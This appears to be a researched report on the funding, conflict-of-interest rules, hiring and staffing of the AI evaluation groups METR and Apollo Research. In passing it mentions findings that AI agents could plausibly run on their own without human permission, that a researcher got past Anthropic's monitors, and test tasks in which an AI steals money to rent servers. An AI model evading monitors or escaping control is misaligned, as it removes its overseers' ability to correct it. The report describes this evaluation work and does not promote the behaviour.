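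METR's own tax return also suggests that ARC's payment came in 2024. According to ProPublica, METR took in $13,639,155 that year and spent $8,234,524. The difference, $5,404,631, equals METR's net assets at the end of the year, so it must have started the year with none and counted ARC's money as income. Subtracting ARC's payment leaves $9,085,220 of new money, nearly all of it donations.

With that payment, METR ended its first year as a separate organisation with enough money for almost eight months at its 2024 rate of spending. It would otherwise have had about $850,000, enough for five weeks.

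The $8.2 million slightly understates what the team cost, because ARC kept paying some of METR's staff for part of 2024. METR's return shows that six people, including Barnes and Painter, also received pay from a related organisation. Kyle Scott, who was treasurer of both groups, received $94,127, which matches the figure in ARC's return. ARC covered roughly 30% of the year's pay for most of the six, so METR probably took over the payroll in the spring.

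The split halved ARC's assets, from $7.4 million to $3.7 million. Excluding the transfer, ARC spent about $4.5 million in 2024, more than three times what the whole organisation spent in 2022, and took in $5.2 million. Only a small part of that spending can have gone to METR's staff, so the theorists had plenty of money after the evaluators left. Donors might have given them even more if METR had never existed, but the accounts contain no evidence that the evaluators left the alignment team short of money.

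### METR's donors from late 2024

METR announced its first very large award in October 2024, in *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. The Audacious Project, which is housed at TED, brings together wealthy donors to fund a few ambitious projects each year. It raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND, and about $17 million of that was for METR. METR would use its share to test whether AI systems could act autonomously, while RAND would focus on how people might misuse them.

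METR's share of the award was worth about two years of spending at its 2024 rate. METR received only $9.1 million in new money in 2024, so that year's accounts can include at most about half of that share.

The award also gave METR a wider range of donors. Those who work with the Audacious Project include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, though they may not all have paid for Canary. The Audacious Project also supported a school meals programme and an Argentine team of forensic anthropologists that year. Few of these donors are likely to have been choosing between METR and an alignment group, so the award probably took little or no money from alignment research.

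METR now lists many supporters, including established American foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, as well as Schmidt Sciences, staff of the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. The UK AI Security Institute is both a donor and a partner. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

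Donors closer to the AI safety community have given METR smaller sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* reports that in the fund's 2025 round, Tallinn gave METR $120,000 and pledged another $428,000 to match other donations. Palisade depended more on this kind of support. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Palisade Research* records $10,000 from the same round and a matching pledge of $1,123,000, which Palisade could collect in full only by raising the same amount elsewhere.

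Late in 2025, METR told donors that in 2026 it could make excellent use of about $5 million in each of its three main areas of work. The total of about $15 million was nearly twice what it spent in 2024. By August 2026, METR had raised $71 million in commitments, more than four times that total, though some of the money may be for later years.

### Apollo's first backers

Apollo's total income is harder to establish because it was a sponsored project. The best account of its first year is its 2023 application on Manifund, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. Manifund is a website where donors give budgets to selected people, called regrantors, who decide which projects to support. Apollo at first declined to publish a list of its funders there. After a question from Manifund's Austin Chen, it asked its biggest funders for permission to publish the amounts.

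Apollo received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and less than $200,000 from everyone else. Two regrantors then added $300,000. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied at least 60% of Apollo's startup money. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists the exact sum as $1,535,480, awarded in June 2023. Open Philanthropy later gave $2,178,700 for general support.

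Apollo estimated that each new technical employee would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing, benefits and visas. At the middle of that range, its 15 people in May 2024 would cost $3 million a year, so the two grants together would have covered about 15 months.

The discussion on Manifund also suggests that Apollo competed with alignment researchers for money. Evan Hubinger, one of the two regrantors, wrote that Apollo's agenda was close to the one he would design for a new alignment organisation. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, thought donors should be wary of funding independent researchers until groups like Apollo were fully funded. If donors followed that advice, some independent researchers lost grants because of Apollo. But Abramovitch thought those researchers would do better work at Apollo than alone.

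By May 2024 Apollo Research had received donations from seven sources and won two commercial contracts. By the end of the year it had commercial income from both governments and developers of frontier models. It had told donors on Manifund that it planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year, but it did not make the change or raise the accompanying seed round until January 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two 2026 grants to the new company for its work on scheming and governance, $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz.

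### What fundraising cost Apollo

Apollo's leaders found that fundraising took much more time than they expected and left them less time for research and management. Apollo hasn't published how many hours they spent on it, but in December 2024 it was the only challenge from the previous report that they hadn't been able to resolve. Apollo's spending in each of the first three quarters of 2024 was within 3% of its budget, so overspending wasn't the cause.

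Apollo's popularity was part of the trouble. Several funders assumed that others had already met its needs, or gave less because they expected others to give more. Each decision was reasonable, but together they left Apollo collecting many partial gifts, each of which took time to secure. Apollo thought it could usefully spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year, but had raised about $2.5 million by the time of the Manifund grants. For comparison, it noted that Redwood Research had started with $10 million and received as much again a year later.

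Some donors deliberately held back funding. Hubinger and others worried that Apollo would hire too fast. Apollo replied that its people already worked well together, that it had more experiments than its staff could run, and that it could always pause hiring later. It had hoped to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it raised enough money, and it reached 15.

Having only a few months' money in reserve also made hiring harder. Apollo wanted more than ten months' worth because experienced people, especially those with families, are reluctant to join an organisation that might run out. In late 2024 it had about nine months' worth on average, and it aimed never to have less than six. It was seeking seven-figure annual commitments, one of which would have eased the problem. Until it got one, its leaders had to raise money for the next year's salaries while running the research.

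### The rules about company money

METR and Apollo take opposite approaches to accepting payment from the companies whose models they test. The table shows these approaches alongside their other income and compares both organizations with FAR.AI, using the funders listed in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

| Source | METR | Apollo | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Not among the donors METR names, but it supported ARC | $3.7 million in two grants | A principal supporter |
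| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $120,000 in 2025, plus up to $428,000 in matching money | About $500,000 in 2023 and $315,000 in 2026 | A principal supporter |
| Governments | Donation from the UK institute; contract with the European AI Office | Contracts, including one with the UK institute | Contract with the European AI Office |
| AI companies | No money, but free model access | Paid contracts | Money from the AI Safety Fund, which an industry body supports |

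METR accepts no money from AI companies, but the companies give it free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. METR uses the tokens for engineering as well as for tests and research. They are a subsidy, since a group that runs AI agents all day would otherwise have large bills, but METR doesn't publish their value.

METR has also tightened its rules on gifts from AI companies' employees. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR would accept these gifts but refuse them from senior decision-makers and keep the total below half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". According to METR's *Why donate?*, the group no longer accepts any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This probably costs METR money, because many of the people who care about AI risk and can afford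 large gifts work at those companies.

Under METR's current rule, Apollo could not have accepted its Manifund money. Hubinger and the other regrantor, Tristan Hume, directed the $300,000 to Apollo while working at Anthropic, whose models Apollo would later test. They were giving away other people's money and explained their reasons in public. Hubinger also disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn.

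Apollo Research argues that evaluators, like testers in older industries, should receive a fair price for their work, because otherwise charitable donors have to pay for testing the products of very large companies. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo's safeguards. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, or if the work would misrepresent its research. It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

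These rules address the more obvious ways of buying a result. They don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one client, so a developer that became a large customer could influence Apollo just by being able to leave. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it depends on continued donations.

### What free access costs

A company that gives METR free access can also take it away, and critics argue that this gives METR a reason to be lenient. One reply is that METR could now afford to pay for tokens. That would address the concern about the subsidy, but METR would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models and internal records, which isn't for sale.

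METR has published findings that were embarrassing for companies that gave it access. Four companies let it use their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission, though only on a small scale. It also reported that its researcher had needed only modest effort to get past Anthropic's monitors. But a company that expected much worse results could have refused to take part, so the published reports may overstate how much bad news companies will tolerate.

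Access also affects what METR can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

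METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It did so, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silence, but outsiders still can't check the reasoning. They have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters most when readers can see the least evidence.

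### Shared funders and board members

Bass (2026), a commentator on X, argued that METR depended on Anthropic because Good Ventures holds a large amount of Anthropic stock and funds much of the AI safety community. If Anthropic does well, Good Ventures has more to give away. Bass concluded that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll.

The argument has some force for the community as a whole. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz also invested in it, and both have given money to Apollo. Evaluators who expect to apply to the same few donors throughout their careers might avoid offending them without being asked.

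The objection is much weaker for METR, whose list of named supporters doesn't include Good Ventures. The clearest link is the $1.25 million Good Ventures gave ARC, about an eighth of ARC's income in 2023. If the same share of the money ARC passed on to METR came from Good Ventures, it would have made up about 4% of METR's income in 2024. More may have reached METR through pooled funds, but this seems unlikely to have made METR dependent on Anthropic's share price. The objection fits Apollo better, because most of its initial money came from Open Philanthropy. Yet Apollo published a damning result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

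Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was an officer of ARC in 2023 and advised Barnes's project while Open Philanthropy was supporting ARC. He is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model Claude the project was testing. The project found that the models mostly lacked the abilities it tested for. Nothing suggests that Karnofsky influenced the results, though a financial auditor could hardly have had an adviser with such ties.

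METR's 2024 return doesn't list Karnofsky among its officers or directors, but it does list Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. This raises a smaller concern because FAR.AI receives money from the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. METR takes no money from the fund. It says it tries to prevent conflicts of interest and, in its reports on companies, discloses any that remain.

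Recusing individuals from an evaluation works when only a few people have a conflict of interest. It can't help when the conflict involves a donor who funds the whole organisation, because then all the staff share it. The main protection is to have enough unconnected donors that the organisation could cope with losing any one of them. METR has moved a long way towards this since 2024, and Apollo is relying more on customers.

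## Whom did they hire, and where did people go when they left?

METR and Apollo hired most of their first researchers from among people who already worried about AI risk, while several of the engineers who built METR's testing software came from ordinary technology companies. Much less is public about what people did after leaving, but most of the few whose next jobs are known stayed in or near AI safety.

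### What the jobs involved

Evaluators spend much of the day watching a model attempt a task and working out why it succeeded or failed. At the end of 2023, METR advertised for a research assistant to do this work. The assistant would read transcripts (the full records of what an AI agent wrote and did) and note the agent's mistakes and anything impressive. They would also build new tasks and change the software around the model to see whether it could do more. METR wanted someone who understood language models, could write scripts to run experiments, and was willing to check large amounts of data by hand. It didn't ask for a degree, publications or a background in alignment.

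Research engineers did similar work with more responsibility. In 2024 METR wanted them to produce tasks that could show whether a model was dangerous, and to measure how much the results depended on the methods testers used to draw out its abilities. The main requirements were experience in Python programming or machine learning engineering, and experience using language models. Optional skills included knowledge of fraud, identity checks, hacking and how AI companies run their largest models, which would help in writing a task where, for example, an AI steals money to rent servers. METR also thought that experience designing coursework or work tests for people could be useful.

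Other staff kept the tests running. METR's Engineering Lead oversaw the platform that ran its agents and managed the engineers who extended it. For a Senior Software Engineer in 2025, METR asked for experience with cloud computing and large, reliable systems, as many software companies would. It had also advertised for a human data lead to recruit and manage the contractors who gave feedback on agents' behaviour.

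In its first open hiring round, in 2023, Apollo Research planned to make two to four offers for evaluations and one to three for interpretability. The evaluators would prompt models, build agents from them, and fine-tune them to see what dangerous behaviour they could produce. The interpretability researchers would do much the same daily work as people on published projects, but on an approach that Apollo was keeping private. Two of the eight people Apollo named in the advertisement did no technical research. Chris Akin was the chief operating officer, and Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir worked on policy.

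By December 2025 Apollo Research was advertising a much wider range of jobs. It still wanted research scientists, but it was also looking for an engineer to test new models from the major AI companies every couple of weeks, two software engineers for its internal tools, its first full-time lawyer or compliance specialist, and someone in Washington whose work included handling relations with US intelligence agencies. Few of these jobs would have suited a typical alignment researcher, and some would have suited people new to the subject of AI risk.

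### How hiring worked

Barnes first hired people by the hour and offered permanent jobs to some who did well. In 2022 Barnes told prospective contractors that skills in web development, machine learning or cleaning up data would improve their chances of a full-time job. METR later used research assistant jobs in much the same way. In December 2023 it reported that many of its assistants from earlier that year had become full-time researchers, and that both sides had found the period useful for judging fit. METR gave no number, but the project had only about 20 to 25 people over the whole of 2023, so "many" probably meant fewer than ten. METR also had no reason to mention assistants it hadn't kept on.

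Trials for permanent posts were long at first. In September 2022, applicants did a task of two or three hours, then one of five or six hours, for which ARC paid $600. Successful applicants then started a three-month trial, partly because Barnes was still unsure what the roles should be. By the end of 2023, METR typically asked for one to three work tests and one or two interviews, followed by a trial of a few weeks. METR's *Careers* page now describes an in-person trial of about two days.

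The shorter trials probably made it easier to recruit experienced people, because someone with a good job at a technology company would have had to resign to take a three-month trial that might not lead to a lasting job. A recent graduate living on a grant could take that risk. METR learned less about each candidate from the shorter trials, although a work test still shows more than an interview about whether someone can read transcripts carefully or build a working task.

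METR also offered its readers a referral bonus in December 2023. Anyone who recommended a candidate through a form could receive $5,000 if METR contacted and hired that person as a result. The bonus was less than 5% of a research assistant's yearly pay, so it was cheap if it brought in even one person who wouldn't otherwise have applied. It probably also favoured people whom METR's readers already knew.

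Immigration rules gave the evaluators a small advantage. Most American companies must enter an annual lottery to hire a foreigner on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. METR told applicants in 2024 that it could probably sponsor them without the lottery, though it didn't sponsor visas for research assistants, who worked remotely. Apollo, in London, could hire people who couldn't easily move to the United States. Tristan Hume, who donated to Apollo through Manifund, thought this would let it employ talented people whom others were overlooking.

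Hiring at Apollo was slower than its leaders wanted. In 2023 they told donors that most rounds took three months from the job advertisement to the new hire's first day. A good candidate could easily accept another offer in that time.

### What they paid

The evaluators' lowest-paid staff earned much less than a researcher at a large AI company, but pay at METR rose quickly. Barnes paid her contractors $50 an hour in 2022, or about $104,000 for a full-time year. At the end of 2023, METR advertised a research assistant post at $108,000. ARC's *Early 2022 hiring round* had offered alignment theorists $150,000 to $400,000, so early evaluation work was a lower-paid way into ARC.

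In 2024, METR advertised a salary of $275,000 to $315,000 for a Head of People, a senior role building its systems for recruiting and keeping staff. Its top advertised salary in 2026 was $503,000, for a Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution.

| Job | Advertised | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theorist, ARC | Early 2022 | $150,000–$400,000 |
| Contractor, ARC Evals | July 2022 | About $104,000 if full-time |
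| Research assistant, METR | December 2023 | $108,000 |
| Research scientist, METR | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| Research engineer, METR | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| Evaluation production manager, METR | 2024 | $209,000–$555,000 |
| Head of People, METR | 2024 | $275,000–$315,000, or less for a junior candidate |
| Evaluation execution, METR | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |

METR's actual pay in 2024 was closer to the bottom of these ranges. ProPublica's copy of its tax return lists six technical staff who received between $144,693 and $243,560 from METR. Two of them also received money from ARC. Including the ARC money, the highest total on the return was $268,462, for Tao Lin, a member of the technical staff. Barnes received $248,374, less than Lin or Chris Painter, who was then on the policy staff.

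METR's tax return lists only officers and the best-paid employees, so it doesn't show what junior staff earned. It may also understate some salaries, because it shows only part of a year's pay for anyone who joined partway through the year. But even the lowest salary METR advertised for an experienced Head of People was higher than anyone's total pay on the return. METR was either raising everyone's pay or offering new senior recruits more than it had paid the people who built the organisation.

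In mid-2023 Apollo budgeted $150,000 to $250,000 a year for each new technical employee, including overheads, so salaries were lower than that. It told Manifund's donors that a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000 before shares, or roughly $320,000 to $530,000. It said the big AI companies paid 2 to 10 times as much as it did, and it hoped to narrow the gap to between 1.5 and 5 times. A tenth of the top of Anthropic's range would be only £42,000, so the tenfold figure probably reflects shares or a few exceptionally well-paid researchers.

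Apollo lost candidates to industry in its first year, partly because of pay. Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on Manifund, thought several of Apollo's staff could have been working at the top AI companies and had taken a significant pay cut to join. Those who accepted therefore probably cared about the work, but Apollo could have missed equally committed people who couldn't afford the pay cut.

METR now promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and its highest advertised pay in 2026 was close to the top of Anthropic's 2023 range in London. The comparison leaves out the shares that AI companies also offer.

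In 2023 Apollo thought many talented people in AI safety couldn't find a job and were moving from one short grant to the next. In 2026 Barnes complained that she couldn't find enough people. Both can be true, because Apollo was describing people who wanted to enter the field, while METR needed people who could run difficult evaluations with little supervision. Beginners take time to become experienced staff, especially if the experienced people are too busy to train them.

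New laws may worsen the shortage. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits of AI companies, and that a Massachusetts bill would require independent risk evaluations about every four months. She found that supporters of these laws worried too few people had the skills to carry them out.

### Where the hires came from

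Neither METR nor Apollo publishes a full list of its hires and their previous jobs. The best evidence is launch announcements and staff biographies, which are often only a few sentences long and leave out much of a person's career. They show the main routes into the two groups but not what share of staff took each.

METR recruited several engineers from the software industry, according to its biographies. Maksym Taran had worked on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and on Google's internal programming tools. Kathy Garcia had spent six years at Benchling, building software for biotechnology laboratories. Mischa Spiegelmock had co-founded two software companies. Brian Goodrich, one of Barnes's first contractors, had written software for an energy efficiency start-up and also practised forecasting. Neev Parikh, who worked on METR's tests of AI research ability, had been at the payments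 company Stripe, according to MATS's *Neev Parikh*.

The people who decided what to test more often came from the AI safety field. Before joining OpenAI, Barnes worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. Josh Clymer, who developed METR's threat models, had published technical AI safety research and managed projects at the Center for AI Safety. Megan Kinniment, the first author of METR's 2023 replication study, studied physics, then spent time at two research groups concerned with the long-term future, the Centre on Long-Term Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's *Megan Kinniment*.

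METR had more reason to look outside the field for engineers than for threat modellers, though this division isn't strict. An engineer can build a system that runs a hundred agents without having an opinion on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. It is harder to come up with a scenario in which an AI escapes human control, and break it into tasks, without having thought about the subject for some time.

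Apollo started with a narrower group. All six of its technical staff in mid-2023 had done alignment research on interpretability, evaluations or both. Akin, by contrast, had spent more than 15 years helping start-ups grow and had expanded teams to more than 75 people. Apollo's later hires are harder to trace, so its founding team may not be representative of the 19 people it had in 2025.

Some people fit several categories. Hobbhahn was a student when McAleese counted the field in 2022, but he had also been through MATS and done alignment research. Hume, who worked at Anthropic, credited him with contributing to the company's interpretability work. Apollo could therefore be seen as bringing a new person into the field or taking one away, depending on whether he is counted as a student or an alignment researcher. The number of METR staff who had already been working on alignment is disputed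 for much the same reason.

METR has since hired more established people. Its staff page in November 2026 included Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt, a former Redwood researcher. Rif A. Saurous came from Google and the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. These hires are consistent with Barnes's complaint about the shortage of experienced staff, but they came too late to explain METR's growth in 2023 and 2024, when it relied more on contractors, research assistants and engineers.

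### Alumni of training programmes

MATS, which pairs trainees with established researchers for 12 weeks, supplied people to both groups early on. Three of its trainees worked on Barnes's project in the summer of 2022, and Hobbhahn trained at MATS before starting Apollo. When it advertised its ninth programme, MATS claimed to have supported more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. It said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded organisations in the field, including Apollo.

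MATS also said that more than 200 alumni worked at employers that included METR, Apollo, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute, but that total doesn't show how many worked for the evaluators. METR and Apollo had about 50 staff between them in September 2025, so even if all of those staff had been through MATS, at least 150 of the alumni must have worked elsewhere.

The 80% figure depends on what counts as working on AI safety. MATS published more detailed results for people who received a research extension after its spring 2024 programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work, close to 80% in total. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were independent researchers, 22% were pursuing doctorates and 17% had no job yet. Judging by these percentages, the group had about 18 people, so 6% would be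 one person.

Soon after the programme, people working in the field often had a grant or a doctoral place rather than a job. Most of this group had wanted to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One small group can't show what happened to all 450, and some of its members may have found jobs later, but the result supports Apollo's view that the field had more capable beginners than places for them.

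Alumni surveys can also be skewed by who chooses to reply. MATS's 2025 survey had 123 self-selected respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the survey, warns that they were disproportionately successful or still engaged with the programme. People who had left AI safety had less reason to reply. The analysis also treats alumni's views of how much MATS helped them as opinions, not measurements of its effect.

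In an earlier MATS survey of its alumni's careers, one of about 80 respondents credited the programme with Apollo's existence. MATS may well have helped, since Hubinger, one of Apollo's early backers, mentored Hobbhahn there. But several of Apollo's founders already had research careers and had worked together, so they might have started something similar without MATS. MATS also selects people who are already keen to work on AI safety, so some of the 80% who entered the field would have done so anyway.

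### Where people went

Sharkey and Bushnaq, who left Apollo's interpretability team for Goodfire, are the clearest example of a move to a company. Goodfire isn't one of the frontier developers that Apollo tests. The best-known move to government is Christiano's, to the US AI Safety Institute, though his departure was a bigger loss for ARC's theory team than for the evaluators.

In this small field, people who leave an organisation often keep working with it. Rajiv Dattani, METR's chief operating officer in 2024, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, and still sits on METR's board. He had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Abele likewise stayed on METR's board after going on leave.

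METR describes Goodrich as a former member of its technical staff, but it also credits him as a contributor to a November 2026 study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). He may have returned or helped from outside. Counting him simply as a departure would exaggerate what METR lost.

METR's tax return gives a rough idea of how many others left. It names six technical staff in 2024, and only one of them appears to be among the 25 METR listed in November 2026, assuming that Harold Broadley on the return is Thomas Broadley on the staff page. METR marks Garcia as a former employee. Some of the other four may have moved into leadership, as Painter did, so five is an upper limit on departures from this group. Kinniment and Lucas Sato, the first two authors of the 2023 study, are both still at METR.

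If most of those four did leave, METR had to replace experienced engineers and researchers while it was trying to grow. Its increase from about 20 people in mid-2024 to 35 two years later would then considerably understate how many people it hired. Departures at that rate are common in technology companies, but they do more harm in a small group, where one person may be the only one who understands part of the testing system.

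METR's biographies of former staff usually describe their work before METR but not after it. Garcia's, for instance, mentions Benchling but no later employer. People could therefore have left METR for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind without the biographies showing it, and given the pay at those companies, some probably did.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticised this movement of staff as a "revolving door". He noted that the same names recur across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, citing Dattani as an example. He also described the career of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and now leads Guidelight, which he co-founded. Longview's pooled funds have supported METR.

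These careers show that a small network of people fills many of the senior jobs in testing, grantmaking and the AI companies. Bak-Coleman's examples don't show that anyone softened a finding, and a field with a few hundred people could hardly avoid some overlap. METR could also use the inside knowledge that people like Barnes and Cunningham brought from OpenAI. It is a harder problem when testers hope to work next for the company whose model they are testing. Rules against holding the company's shares or taking its money don't remove the incentive to please it, and the gap in pay makes that incentive stronger.

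## Did they take people away from alignment research or bring in new ones?

METR took few people directly from alignment jobs. Of its 31 to 35 staff in early 2026, two to six had held full-time technical AI safety jobs before joining. But at least 15 already belonged to the AI safety community, and some of those would probably have become alignment researchers if METR hadn't hired them. Apollo relied more on people who had already done alignment research, though it paid some of them to continue studying how models work internally.

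### Three tests for a new hire

The simplest test is what job the person held before. If METR recruits someone from a company's alignment team, that team has lost a researcher, and a staff biography will usually show it. Another test is whether the person already belonged to the AI safety community. People can belong for years without a safety job, by running a student group, going to summer fellowships or working for a foundation that funds the field. The hardest test is what work the person would have done if the organisation that hired them hadn't existed.

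How these nonprofits affected the amount of alignment research depends on what jobs their employees would otherwise have taken, which nobody can observe. Employees' previous jobs and community ties offer clues, but these often conflict.

Suppose a computer science student spends two summers on safety fellowships and joins METR after graduating. The student is new to the field judging by previous jobs, but not judging by community ties. Without METR, the student might have joined an alignment team or a bank. If it was the alignment team, alignment research has lost someone, but the loss would not show up in any alignment group's staff pages.

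Judging hires by their previous work can also overstate the loss to alignment research. In 2023 some alignment researchers were living on short grants. If one of them joined Apollo when a grant ran out, the hire would look like a loss. But if nobody was going to renew the grant and the researcher would have gone back to ordinary software work, Apollo kept that person in the field.

Technical AI safety also includes evaluations, so people who leave technical safety jobs to join these nonprofits have not necessarily left alignment research. For example, someone who moves to METR from the UK institute's testing team was already working on evaluations.

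### The argument on LessWrong

The most detailed public evidence comes from an argument that began over changes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, although version 2 let it lower the required safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long LessWrong post. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

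Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the whole strategy had failed and had used up much of the community's effort. About three years earlier, he wrote, people worried about AI had to decide what to ask for. Some, including Habryka, wanted to tell governments that AI was already moving too fast and should slow down. Others wanted if-then commitments, which companies and officials might accept even if they doubted that AI was dangerous yet. Most of the community's resources went to the second plan. METR and Apollo would measure what models could do, which was the "if", and people inside companies and governments would work on the "then".

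Habryka called this the decision that had most affected where people in AI safety worked. When another commenter said he was overstating the share of effort involved, he guessed that about 60% of the community's talent and funding had moved to plans of this kind.

Habryka was more concerned about losing generalists, founders and good communicators than about losing alignment researchers. He thought people in policy should have been talking directly to politicians about the risk of extinction, and later in the exchange he said that more technical safety work was among the less valuable things people could do. So even if he was right about METR and Apollo, they might have taken lobbyists from the field instead of alignment researchers.

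Barnes didn't think METR had used much of the community's talent, especially its experienced technical people. She wrote that only two or three of METR's current employees had been working on technical AI safety before they joined. She said she kept track of this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work.

Another commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff and listed 14 people who had been around AI safety for roughly four to eight years. The commenter thought they would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist. Barnes replied that she had meant people with full-time technical safety jobs. She went through the 14 one by one and added a fifteenth, whom she considered the clearest example of what she had meant. She also edited her first comment to specify full-time roles and acknowledged that the original was an overstatement,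 and the commenter agreed.

### Counting METR's staff

Barnes and the commenter disagreed more about which test to apply than about the 15 people. The table sorts the 15 using Barnes's descriptions and shows the running total as a share of METR's headcount. The exchange took place between September 2025, when METR had an estimated 31 staff, and summer 2026, when it had 35, so the table gives shares for both.

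| What the person did before METR | People | Running total | Share of METR's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly had a full-time technical safety job | 2 | 2 | 6% |
| Barnes would count them, but as untypical examples | 2 | 4 | 11–13% |
| Doubtful: AI grantmaking, or a research post that may not have been full-time | 2 | 6 | 17–19% |
| Studied, or did safety research only in fellowships, internships or other short posts | 4 | 10 | 29–32% |
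| Policy, grantmaking, management or community projects | 5 | 15 | 43–48% |

If only full-time technical safety jobs count, METR had hired between two and six people from the field. Barnes's "two or three" fits the two clear cases plus one of the two unusual ones. The other was Barnes herself, whose earlier work at OpenAI most people would call technical safety work. Saying that METR took her from alignment research is a little odd, since she founded the project, but her move into evaluation belongs in the count.

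If about seven in ten METR employees were technical at the time of the exchange, as in November 2026, METR had 22 to 25 technical staff, and six people would be about a quarter of them.

Judging by community ties, at least 15 of the staff, nearly half, were already in the field. The true number is probably higher, because the commenter listed only the names they recognised at once and expected to find more. The list would also miss anyone who had read about AI risk for years without becoming known in the community.

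Any estimate of what these people would otherwise have done is a guess. The commenter thought that all 14 would be doing related work, but that includes policy and grantmaking. Barnes said that more than one of them had been unusually easy to hire without taking them from something valuable, at least for a time. If all six people in the first three rows and two of the four in the next row would have done technical safety work elsewhere, that makes eight people, about a quarter of METR's staff. Some of the eight might have tested models at the UK institute or at a company, in which case alignment research lost fewer than eight. But some of the staff whom nobody named would probably also have joined an alignment team.

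The count also leaves out people who had left METR. Josh Clymer, for example, had published technical safety research before joining but was on neither list. The highest-paid person on METR's 2024 tax return shares a name with one of the experienced safety researchers whom Barnes listed as working at Anthropic. If they are the same person, METR hired and lost another researcher whom the count misses. Including former staff would raise the number of technical safety researchers METR had ever hired, but it would also raise the total number of hires.

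Barnes noted that two of the six had joined only very recently, which counts in METR's favour. The list therefore includes at most four people with full-time technical safety experience who were at METR for most of its growth between 2022 and 2025.

### Whether METR's later hires change the result

Greenblatt, the best-known later hire, meets all three tests. In June 2026, Greenblatt's LessWrong profile still listed the job of chief scientist at Redwood Research, one of the main independent alignment groups. By late November, METR listed Greenblatt among its 25 technical staff. The Redwood job was a full-time technical safety job, and Greenblatt was well known in the community and would almost certainly have gone on doing safety research without METR.

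This makes little difference to the numbers. Adding Greenblatt to the other six gives seven, or a fifth of a staff of 35, assuming all six had stayed, which they may not have. Only three of the 15 people in the table are among the technical staff METR listed in November. At least two of the other 12 are in its leadership, and the rest may work on policy or have left.

A head count also gives a chief scientist the same weight as a new graduate. Redwood had only 12 to 15 research staff in 2022, and a group that small depends heavily on whoever chooses its projects. Redwood could fill the post, but perhaps not with someone as good. The loss to alignment research might still be smaller than it looks, because METR was by then studying how to monitor AI agents that might misbehave, which is close to Redwood's work.

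Other recent recruits, such as Saurous from Google and the economist Cunningham from OpenAI, came from jobs further from alignment research, and neither move shows that the field lost anyone. METR's list gives names and job titles but not previous employers, so its 2026 hires may have come from alignment research more or less often than its staff of early 2026 did.

### Did if-then commitments draw people to the evaluators?

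Habryka's argument depends partly on why people joined. He recalled assessing METR and Apollo for grants and talking to many people who were considering them. He said the case for if-then commitments had seemed central to those conversations, though he wasn't overwhelmingly confident. Mowshowitz took the same view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the point of concentrating on METR and Apollo was that their tests could trigger a promised response.

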